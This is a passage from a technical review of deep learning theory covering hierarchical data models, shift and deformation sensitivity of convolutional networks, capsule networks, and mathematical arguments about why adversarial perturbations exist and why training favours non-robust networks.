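For the example this is 8 × 8<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs.

The explanation starts with counting how often each of the 64 possible pairs of symbols appears as the first pair in the input, for each class. Because the rules are random, some pairs are more common in one class than in another. Synonyms have the same frequencies apart from chance, since they stand for the same higher-level symbol and the generator chooses among them at random. Pairs with matching frequencies across the classes are therefore probably synonyms.

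This works only if the differences between pairs exceed the sampling noise. From a given class there are 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 routes down to the first pair, which lead to 64 possible pairs, so about eight routes lead to each. If the routes were independent, their number would typically vary by √8, or 35% of the average. This is the signal. In a training set of $P$ examples, each pair appears in that position in each class about $P/512$ times. With 4,096 examples that is eight times, and the sampling noise is also 35%. In general,

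$$
\left(\frac{m^L}{m v}\right)^{-1/2} = \left(\frac{P}{n_c\, m v}\right)^{-1/2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad P = n_c\, m^L .
$$

Cagnetta and colleagues also give a fuller calculation without the independence assumption. For a simplified two-layer network that receives a single patch, they show that one step of gradient descent changes the weights by amounts that depend only on these counts. Synonyms therefore get nearly the same internal representation. The network can then treat each pair as one symbol, which shortens the input and leaves one fewer level to learn.

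They checked that trained networks do this by swapping pairs for random synonyms and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. For a network trained on exactly the task in the table, once the training set reached about the size at which the test error fell, swaps at the lowest level no longer changed the activations from the second layer onward, and swaps one level up no longer changed them from the third layer onward.

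A control experiment supports the idea that deep convolutional networks rely on these correlations to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every group equally common in every class, which kept the hierarchy but left no small part of the input correlated with the label. The networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

Depth also matters. In tests with two levels, two-layer fully connected networks needed training examples in proportion to the number of possible inputs. In the three-level case, that would mean millions of examples instead of thousands. Deep networks failed similarly when the training setup kept their features almost fixed. Deep fully connected networks succeeded, so the advantage of depth does not depend on convolution.

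### Proofs and less rigid hierarchies

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that gradient descent can learn the model with about $m^L$ examples, ignoring smaller factors. Their convolutional network differs a good deal from an ordinary one because its filters match the branching of the data and it learns one layer at a time, each time predicting the label from just the first patch at that level. The proof shows only that deep networks succeed, so the claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that a related algorithm also recovers the hidden levels, by clustering groups of symbols according to their context and treating each cluster as a new symbol.

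In the original model, every part has the same size and a fixed position. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol turn into two or three lower-level symbols, so the learner has to work out where one part ends and the next begins, and the same short stretch of input can have several readings. The number of examples needed still grew only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules, for both convolutional networks and transformers. When the input left the class uncertain, the networks' loss approached the lowest that any classifier could reach. This model is closer to photographs, in which parts vary in size and have no marked boundaries, though every branch still has the same number of levels.

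Architecture can affect how quickly a network learns the hierarchy. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the others. Their theory predicts that each further level multiplies the data needed by $m$, the number of synonyms, for a convolutional network and by $m^2$ for a transformer. With eight synonyms, those factors are 8 and 64. The measured learning curves agreed with the theory. Networks with local filters but separate weights at every position learned the later levels about as slowly as the transformers, so the convolutional networks' advantage came mainly from weight sharing. However, their filters exactly matched the data's branching, which no filter does for photographs.

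### One-pixel shifts

A network that has learned the parts of an object should recognise the object anywhere in the picture. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that moving a photograph by one pixel could change the top label up to 30% of the time, even though convolution applies the same filters at every position.

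How often the label changed depended heavily on how Azulay and Weiss moved the photograph. When they shrank it, placed it on a black background and shifted it by one pixel, the label changed for 20% of images with one published version of ResNet-50 and 29% with another. When they instead shifted the window used to crop the photograph, which is closer to how the networks were trained, the label changed for 6% and 14%. Even 6% is a lot, considering that they applied the same kind of shift to every image rather than searching for a harmful one.

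Networks are sensitive to shifts mainly because they shrink their feature maps. Max pooling absorbs a shift only if the pattern stays inside the same block. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Pooling the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in blocks of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Move the values along by one place, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A stride of 2 has the same problem, because the network discards every second output and a shift changes which ones it discards. After several such steps, InceptionResNetV2 keeps only about one position in 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect its output to be exactly unchanged for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

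To fix this, Zhang blurs the feature map slightly before discarding values. The two outputs in the example become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. With the strongest blur, ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of a photograph the same label more often, by 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised this rate by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur.

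Azulay and Weiss regard blurring as a partial solution. Random crops during training also helped only partly, because the networks learned to ignore shifts mainly in images that resembled their training photographs. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) went further by choosing which positions to keep based on the image. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) changed the nonlinear functions as well, so that its networks also ignore shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

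Exact guarantees of this kind often apply to circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other, but a real camera movement brings new pixels into view. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated such movements and could fool networks designed for circular shifts 11% of the time with a one-pixel movement. For leading general-purpose image models, a movement of that size could significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images. Their method reduced the success rate against such models to below 5% but lowered accuracy by 1%. Shifts are one narrow family of changes, and there is evidence that building in invariance to them can make a network less robust to adversarial examples.

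### Smooth deformations

Objects also bend and stretch. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, generated random smooth deformations that move pixels by about one pixel on average. They compared the effect on a network's output $f$ with the effect of random noise:

$$
R_f = \frac{\langle \| f(\tau x) - f(x) \|^2 \rangle}{\langle \| f(x + \eta) - f(x) \|^2 \rangle}
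$$

Here $\tau x$ is the deformed image, $\eta$ is noise that changes the image by the same L2 distance, and the angle brackets stand for a typical value over many images and changes. A ratio of 1 means the network reacts as strongly to a slight deformation as to noise of the same size.

Before training, the ratio $R_f$ was close to 1 for all the architectures examined. Training usually lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks, but raised it for a fully connected network. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, with a correlation of 0.97 on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%, and a ratio of 0.1 to about 6%.

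The ratio can fall because a network becomes less sensitive to deformations or more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise always rose with the amount of training data, while sensitivity to deformations rose or fell depending on the architecture and the data. They suggest that an accurate network's output must change steeply near the boundary between two classes, which makes the network more sensitive to noise overall. Training on more ordinary images therefore made these networks less sensitive to deformations relative to noise, but not more stable in general.

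*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) connected this to the random hierarchy model by adding blank positions, so that the informative symbols could move slightly without changing the class. Networks learned to ignore these movements and swaps of synonyms at the same training-set size. Like synonyms, the displaced versions of a part all have the same correlation with the label, so the network can group them together. With one blank per symbol, the empirical formula implies that a convolutional network needs about four times as many examples as it would without blanks, however many levels there are. Without weight sharing, this factor doubles with every level.

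### Capsule networks

Capsule networks build the relation between parts and wholes into their architecture, whereas ordinary convolutional networks have to learn it from data. Each unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector that describes one entity, including properties such as its position, orientation, colour and texture.

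Suppose one capsule represents a nose and another a mouth. Each predicts where the whole face should be and how it should be tilted. If $u_i$ is the vector of part $i$, its vote for whole $j$ is $W_{ij} u_i$, where $W_{ij}$ is a learned matrix. The network combines the votes as

$$
o_j = \sum_i \gamma_{ij} W_{ij} u_i
$$

and usually rescales the result. It then raises the routing weight $\gamma_{ij}$ for parts whose votes agree and lowers their weights for other wholes. If the mouth is above the nose, the two votes for a face should conflict, and the face capsule should receive little support. The car unit in InceptionV1 also depends on the positions of windows and wheels, but only through fixed filter weights.

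*Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?*, a 2024 workshop paper, tested several capsule architectures on cue-conflict images. Contrary to expectation, they were not consistently more shape-biased than convolutional networks. Their overall performance was also closer to that of convolutional networks than to that of people. Object anagrams would be a better test of whether capsule networks use the arrangement of parts.

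### What carries over to photographs and to adversarial examples

The random hierarchy model shows that deep convolutional networks can learn a hierarchy from labels alone, with a realistic amount of data. Cagnetta and colleagues used it to estimate how many images a network should need to learn CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per part, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak support for the model, because nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10, and with four levels the same formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000.

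A more direct test would be to swap interchangeable parts in photographs and see whether networks stop reacting to the swaps as their accuracy improves. Tomasini and Wyart point out that there is no method for doing this. They suggest using diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into pictures, because the amount of noise controls the scale at which a picture's composition changes. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) analyses these models, using the random hierarchy model as a simplified stand-in for images.

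Small regions are also more informative about the class in photographs than in the model. In the model, a single pair of symbols is only weakly related to the class, so an accurate network has to combine the whole input. The BagNets showed that small patches of a photograph are often enough to classify it, even without their arrangement. The poor anagram scores of ordinary convolutional networks are therefore compatible with their success on synthetic hierarchies, because the networks can learn how parts combine but don't need to for most photographs.

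A network that has learned the hierarchy is not necessarily robust to adversarial perturbations. In the example with eight symbols, replacing one symbol changes the correct class about 70% of the time, because the change has about an 8 in 9 chance of passing through each of the three levels. When the class changes, the network should change its answer too, so such a replacement is not an adversarial example. A slight change to the numbers that encode a symbol is a closer analogue. Each symbol is encoded as eight numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, and someone could change them all by a few hundredths. A network could classify all 16.8 million inputs correctly and still fail on these altered versions, because they never appear in training or testing.

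Petrini et al. and Tomasini and Wyart both say they study typical changes rather than the worst-case changes of adversarial attacks. Attacking networks trained on fewer than 4,096 examples and networks trained on more would show whether learning the true parts makes harmful changes harder to find.

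## Mathematical arguments that small harmful perturbations must exist

Attacks show that existing networks are vulnerable, but not whether a better network could avoid the problem. Several groups have tried to settle this with proofs. Some proofs show that every possible classifier for a certain kind of data must have adversarial examples. Others cover only one family of networks, so a different family might do better. Both kinds apply to image recognition only if their assumptions hold for photographs and trained networks, and often they don't.

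### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the simplest classifier, a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. An attacker who changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases the sum by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

Take a CIFAR-10 image with $n = 3{,}072$ values, a budget of 8/255, and weights that all have the same size, 1/√3072 or 0.018, so that $w$ has length 1. The chosen change moves the score by

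$$
\varepsilon \sqrt{n} = 0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74 .
$$

If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only ε, or 0.03. Choosing the signs to move the score most has an effect √n times as large, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for an ImageNet photograph. This explains why random noise does so little damage and why training on it hardly helps. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel still misclassified 86% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

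Linear classifiers are easy to fool. One that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of them after a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25. But whether a score change of 1.74 is large depends on how far apart the two classes' scores are. If typical images of the two classes differ by 0.2 in every value, always in the direction that the weight favours, their scores differ by 11.1, and a change of 1.74 moves an image less than halfway from one class's typical score to the other's. Both the change and the gap grow with √n, so extra pixels alone do not make this classifier more vulnerable.

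*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) made the condition precise for linear and quadratic classifiers. For each type, the limit on robustness depends on how distinguishable the classes are to a classifier of that type. When the classes are hard to distinguish, no classifier of that type is robust, even if it is accurate.

Deep networks do not share this restriction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent a function that resists small perturbations. They claim that networks in practice are too close to linear, partly because designers choose activation functions, such as the rectified linear unit, that make training easy.

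Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested how linear networks are. A network built from rectified linear units is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with a different slope in each. They computed every region crossed by the straight line from an image to its gradient-sign version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. On average, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. For the same change in input, robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer regions than standard ones, so they were more linear.

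This is strong evidence against excessive linearity as the cause. The one-step attack still works, so small changes do add up, even in functions that are far from linear.

### Distances in high-dimensional space

A more general argument uses concentration of measure, the tendency of points in some high-dimensional spaces to lie close to every set that is not extremely small. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. A classifier that is wrong only where the first coordinate exceeds 0.104 is wrong on just 1% of the sphere. But a typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so a move of about 0.10 takes it into that region. This move is small compared with the distance between two random points on the sphere, which is about 1.41.

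Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that no other arrangement of the errors helps. By a known theorem in geometry, a cap like this one keeps errors as far as possible from the average point. For any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

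$$
\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}} ,
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier would have to cut its errors from one in a hundred to about two in a million.

In one test, a network had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points.

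The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a classifier can avoid all errors on this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs, which suits spheres. With unlimited data, it learned a boundary with no errors and hence no adversarial examples on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest number of examples.

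Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They treat images as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest probability density of class $c$, and let $f_c$ be the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to that class, which must be at most a half. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or within ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

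$$
1 - U_c \Big[ 1 - \Phi\big(a + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big) \Big], \qquad \Phi(a) = 1 - f_c .
$$

Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so $U_c = 10$ and $a = 1.28$. With an L2 budget of 0.5, at least 94% of images are vulnerable, whatever the classifier. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels, although the diagonal of the cube is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. The guarantee is much weaker in the L∞ norm, where a budget of 8/255 ensures only that at least 13% of images are vulnerable.

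If ten classes fill the cube, they must touch one another. When a perfect classifier's boundary is crossed, the image has changed class, so the theorem shows how close the classes are, not that the classifier is flawed. Classes of photographs don't fill the cube, because nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like noise and belongs to no class.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how little of the cube real classes occupy. They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and computed its volume. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the typical volume was about $e^{-0.80 n}$, or 10<sup>−1067</sup>. The density $U_c$ must then be at least 10<sup>1067</sup>, so the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about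 28. A perturbation of that size can change every pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture grey. The volume estimate is rough because it rests on altered copies of only 300 photographs per class, but it would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply at ε = 0.5.

Two other versions of the argument do not need images to fill the cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues (summarised by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues) extended the argument based on classifier errors to any sufficiently concentrated distribution. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image. Such lists are concentrated, so a small change to one reaches the boundary of any classifier, and smoothness limits how much the image changes. Fawzi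 and colleagues also proved that some of these perturbations transfer between accurate classifiers, as happens in practice. But the strength of the bound depends on how smooth the function is, and nobody knows the true function for photographs. A function that changes smoothly from cats to dogs must also produce pictures that are neither, and a change of label may be correct near those pictures.

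Gilmer and colleagues tested their explanation on MNIST. They constructed an error region that contains 1% of the digits but whose average L2 distance from a digit is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors only 1.3 away, about five times closer than its error rate required.

Human vision is another apparent counterexample, because a theorem about every classifier also applies to people, yet people recognise nearly all the images that fool standard networks. Perhaps photographs do not meet the theorem's assumptions, or perhaps people have errors just as close by and nobody has found them, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. The MNIST measurement is better evidence because it avoids this uncertainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also judges that this geometry alone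 probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

Dimension may still play some part. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs at several resolutions and measured the smallest change that fooled them on 90% of the images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on pictures of food, the mean squared change per value fell by a factor of 5.6 as image width increased from 64 to 400 pixels. They conclude that higher resolution makes attacks easier, but the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the L2 length of the change rose from 2.0 to 5.2.

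The measured factor of 5.6 lies between two simple cases. If images filled the cube evenly, the L2 length would have stayed the same and the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 39. If the larger image only repeated each pixel of the smaller one in a block, the change per value needed to fool an ideal classifier would not have fallen. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the measured drop comes from the images and how much from the networks.

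### Networks with random weights

Other theorems assume that the network's weights are random, as they are before training, and assume nothing about how images are distributed. Earlier results covered fully connected networks, and Daniely (2025) extended them to convolutional ones in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*.

The proof rotates the input's channels, which are the values at each position, such as the three colours of a pixel. It applies the same rotation at every position, and a random network is as likely to give any particular score to the rotated input as to the original. Rotations of a high-dimensional space are concentrated in the same way as points on a sphere, so if a sizeable share of all rotations would change the sign of the score, a small rotation usually does. The required distance shrinks as the number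 of channels grows. With only three channels, the formula allows changes larger than the image itself, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary colour picture has a small adversarial perturbation.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a much shorter distance is enough, of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ now counts all the values in the image. In a random network, the score is usually no larger than some constant, the gradient's length is at least some constant, and the gradient barely changes nearby. A single gradient step of fixed length therefore reverses the sign of the score with a probability of at least 95%, however many pixels the image has.

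$\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$ is the root-mean-square pixel value of an image. If that is 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7, and a change of length 0.5 is enough, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. This is the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. Up to the same factor, a change of length 0.5 is also enough for an ImageNet photograph, where spreading it evenly changes each pixel value by only a third of one brightness step.

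The assumptions rule out most real networks. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes rectified linear units. Each layer must also have fewer channels than the one before by some constant factor, but AlexNet's first layer turns three channels into 96. Daniely and Mehalel expect that similar ideas would work for rectified linear units, but have not proved it.

A bigger limitation is that an untrained network's outputs are unrelated to what the image shows. Its scores are nearly tied, and "adversarial" here means only that the sign of the output changes. Training moves the scores of different classes apart and also changes the gradients. Adversarial training also starts from random weights but produces a network that is much harder to fool, so the theorem cannot extend to every trained network. It does show that convolution alone gives no protection and that the vulnerability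 can exist before training.

### The University of Iowa result

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. The simplest case has $n$ classes with one example each, and each example is a list of $n$ independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

Any two examples are about √(2n) apart. The best classifier picks the nearest example, so it tolerates a change of about half that distance, or 39 when $n$ is 3,072. Gao and colleagues compare this classifier with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The weights for a class must then be perpendicular to all $n - 1$ other examples, which leaves only one direction. The example itself has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is typically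 only about 1. An attacker needs to change little more than this component, so the network is only about 1/√n as robust as the best classifier.

Gao and colleagues call this feature compression because the decision uses a small part of the available information. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had already argued that classifiers must ignore much of their input to generalise well, and that this makes them fragile.

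The theory predicted robustness well on small artificial tasks. In one, the inputs had 12 dimensions and the label depended on a single hidden bit. Across 18 trained linear networks, the predicted robustness averaged 0.33 of the best possible, and the measured value was 0.36.

But the fragility in the main example comes from forcing the wrong classes' scores to be exactly zero, which isn't necessary for accuracy. Suppose the weights for each class are instead that class's example. The correct class then gets a score near 3,072, while the others typically score within about 55 of zero. This network is also linear and accurate, but it tolerates nearly as large a change as the nearest-example rule. The theorem shows that one way of fitting the data is fragile, but not whether training on photographs leads to it.

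The result for general nonlinear networks is weaker because it holds only close to a given point, and the factor of 1/√n appears only if the gradients point in random directions. Gao and colleagues tested the idea on only four ImageNet photographs, all of spaniels. The predicted changes were 3% to 8% of half the distance to a similar photograph of an Afghan hound, and the attack needed 6% to 8%. However, pixel distance to another photograph is a poor substitute for the best classifier, because a dog can look quite different without becoming another breed.

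Gao and colleagues list more general data and networks as future work, so their proofs do not establish the University of Iowa's (2026) claim that deep networks are "fundamentally limited when it comes to high‑dimensional data". The title of their short conference version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), is more cautious.

### Too few examples or too few weights

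A robust classifier might exist but still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one.

Their model has two classes with opposite average patterns. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each value averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can multiply each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and use the average of the results as the weights. The table shows the results for a perturbation budget of ε = 0.5.

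| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | 2.0 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | 1.5 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

With one training example, the weights consist mostly of that example's noise. This noise largely cancels on new inputs, so the classifier is accurate. But an attacker who changes every input value by ε shifts the classifier's score by ε times the average size of a weight, or 0.5 × 4.1 = 2.0 per value. The true pattern contributes only 1 per value, so the attack succeeds. With ten examples, the attacker's shift falls to 0.75 per value and the classifier still classifies correctly.

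Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in the first model, every learning method needs extra examples to be robust. If the noise grows with the fourth root of $n$, one example is always enough for high clean accuracy, but robustness takes a number that grows at least as fast as ε²√n / log n. In a second model, where each value is either +1 or −1, a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra examples. The benefit of extra data on CIFAR-10 fits the first model better, but it does not show that photographs resemble either one.

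Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a similar cost in the size of the network. They consider a network with $p$ weights that fits $m$ training examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with distance. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$
L \ge \sqrt{\frac{mn}{p}} .
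$$

On concentrated data, a smooth function is nearly constant, so the probability that any one smooth function matches the noise in all the labels is only about $e^{-mn/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ functions, so $p$ must be at least about $mn/L^2$ for one of them to fit. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take around 154 million weights. Far fewer are enough to fit the labels if the function doesn't have to be smooth.

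This may partly explain why larger networks are more robust. But the result assumes concentrated data, like the theorems about spheres and cubes, and the images measured so far are much more tightly clustered than points spread through a cube. It also limits only the network's steepest slope, which may not be near a typical photograph, and a network with enough weights can still be steep.

### Accuracy at the expense of robustness

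Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described data for which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. The first input value equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other values are each weakly correlated with the label, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak values and η = 0.03, each value alone is barely better than guessing, but their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak value to that of the other class, which reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first value keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn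 +1 into −1.

Each weak value is a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the label on natural data, but a small perturbation can reverse its link to the label. The theorem limits any classifier with 99% accuracy to 19% robust accuracy, however it combines the values. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of the inputs whose first value is misleading. So when the first value points to one class and the weak values to the other, it has to follow the weak values at least 80% of the time. An attacker can make ordinary inputs look exactly like those cases by slightly changing their weak values.

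The trade-off is unavoidable here because the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved the weak values. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real classes do not overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can cover less than a third of the distance to the halfway point between two such images.

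A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images therefore exists. It could give each point the label of the nearest image in the whole dataset, including the test images. This proves only that such a classifier exists and doesn't provide a usable one, because the test labels aren't known in advance and a rule based only on pixel distance to the training images classifies new photographs poorly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy in practice comes from how networks learn and generalise.

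The distance between photographs also does not determine which label an altered photograph should have. A perfectly robust network would have to keep the original label on the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at this same budget, even though people no longer think that label fits.

### Which arguments show necessity

A robust classifier exists for the CIFAR-10 images, so no correct theorem can imply that every classifier must be vulnerable on them at the usual perturbation size. The theorems about spheres, cubes and overlapping classes prove that small harmful perturbations must exist, but only for data that meet their assumptions. Photographs either violate those assumptions or have not been shown to satisfy them. Schmidt and colleagues and Bubeck and Sellke prove weaker results, that robustness in their models requires a minimum amount of data and a minimum number of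 weights, respectively.

The arguments about linear classifiers, random weights and feature compression show only that networks can be vulnerable, and that certain networks typically are. They make it unsurprising that a network can be both accurate and vulnerable. Whether an ordinary convolutional network becomes vulnerable depends on which function it learns, out of the many that fit the photographs.

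## What training selects and how large the resulting decision regions are

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the training images. Researchers mostly study it to explain why networks work on new data, but it may also explain why standard training produces networks that are easy to fool even when robust solutions exist.

### Two networks that fit the same data

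Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs, each a list of 10,000 numbers. Input $i$ has the value 100 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Half the inputs have the label +1 and half have −1. The network has one hidden unit per position. Its output is the sum of the units for the +1 inputs minus the sum of the units for the −1 inputs, and its sign is the label. Here are two possible settings for unit $i$:

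$$
\text{A: } \max(0,\; 0.02\,x_i - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \max(0,\; 0.01\,x_i)
$$

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training input, with the right sign. In network A, all units except the active one are well below their thresholds. An attacker has to raise another value by more than 50 to activate its unit, or lower the 100 by 50 to turn off the active unit, so no change with an L2 length below 50 flips the label.

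In network B, every other unit is exactly at its threshold. The attacker takes an input with label +1 and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to −1 inputs. Each of those units now outputs 0.0004. Together they add up to 2, which lowers the network's output from +1 to −1. The change has a length of only 2.83.

Training favours solutions like B because its weights are smaller and it needs no thresholds. By earlier theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, once a network of this type classifies all its training examples correctly, further training in very small steps turns the weights towards a stationary point of the problem

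$$
\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every training example,}
$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and thresholds and $N_\theta$ is the network's output. For a linear classifier, the solution is the boundary that is farthest from the examples, so small weights and robustness go together. In a two-layer network they can conflict, because the thresholds that protect network A count towards $\|\theta\|^2$.

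Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the $m$ training inputs, each with $d$ values and length $\sqrt{d}$, are nearly at right angles to one another. A network exists that tolerates changes of order $\sqrt{d}$, but as long as neither label is rare, a change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ can fool every network at a stationary point of training. The same change, apart from its sign, works on all the training inputs and on every network that training could reach, however wide. The result therefore reproduces both universal perturbations and transfer between networks.

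The theorem applies only when there are fewer training inputs than dimensions ($d$), and it covers only attacks on the training inputs themselves. In experiments with $d^{1.5}$ random training inputs, a single small change still flipped the classification of every input to which the network gave nearly its lowest score. These inputs made up at least 92% of the training set. Making the network 80 times wider hardly affected the size of the change.

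In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. The training set can then be large, and the result covers new inputs. The trained network classifies nearly all of them correctly, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools it. Again, a network that tolerates changes of order $\sqrt{d}$ exists. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network needs many weights to be smooth, but extra weights don't help in this setting, because training still produces a network that isn't robust.

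### Units that average several patterns

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe what the units learn on clustered data. They call each cluster centre a feature. Take 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 for each label. The centres $\mu_j$ have length 100 and are at right angles, and each input is a centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value. Two hidden units are enough:

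$$
f(x) = \max(0,\, w_+ \cdot x) - \max(0,\, w_- \cdot x), \qquad w_+ = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{j \in +} \mu_j ,
$$

with $w_-$ defined in the same way from the −1 clusters. For an input from any +1 cluster, the first unit outputs about 1 and the second about 0. The noise typically changes the score by less than a tenth, so the network is almost never wrong.

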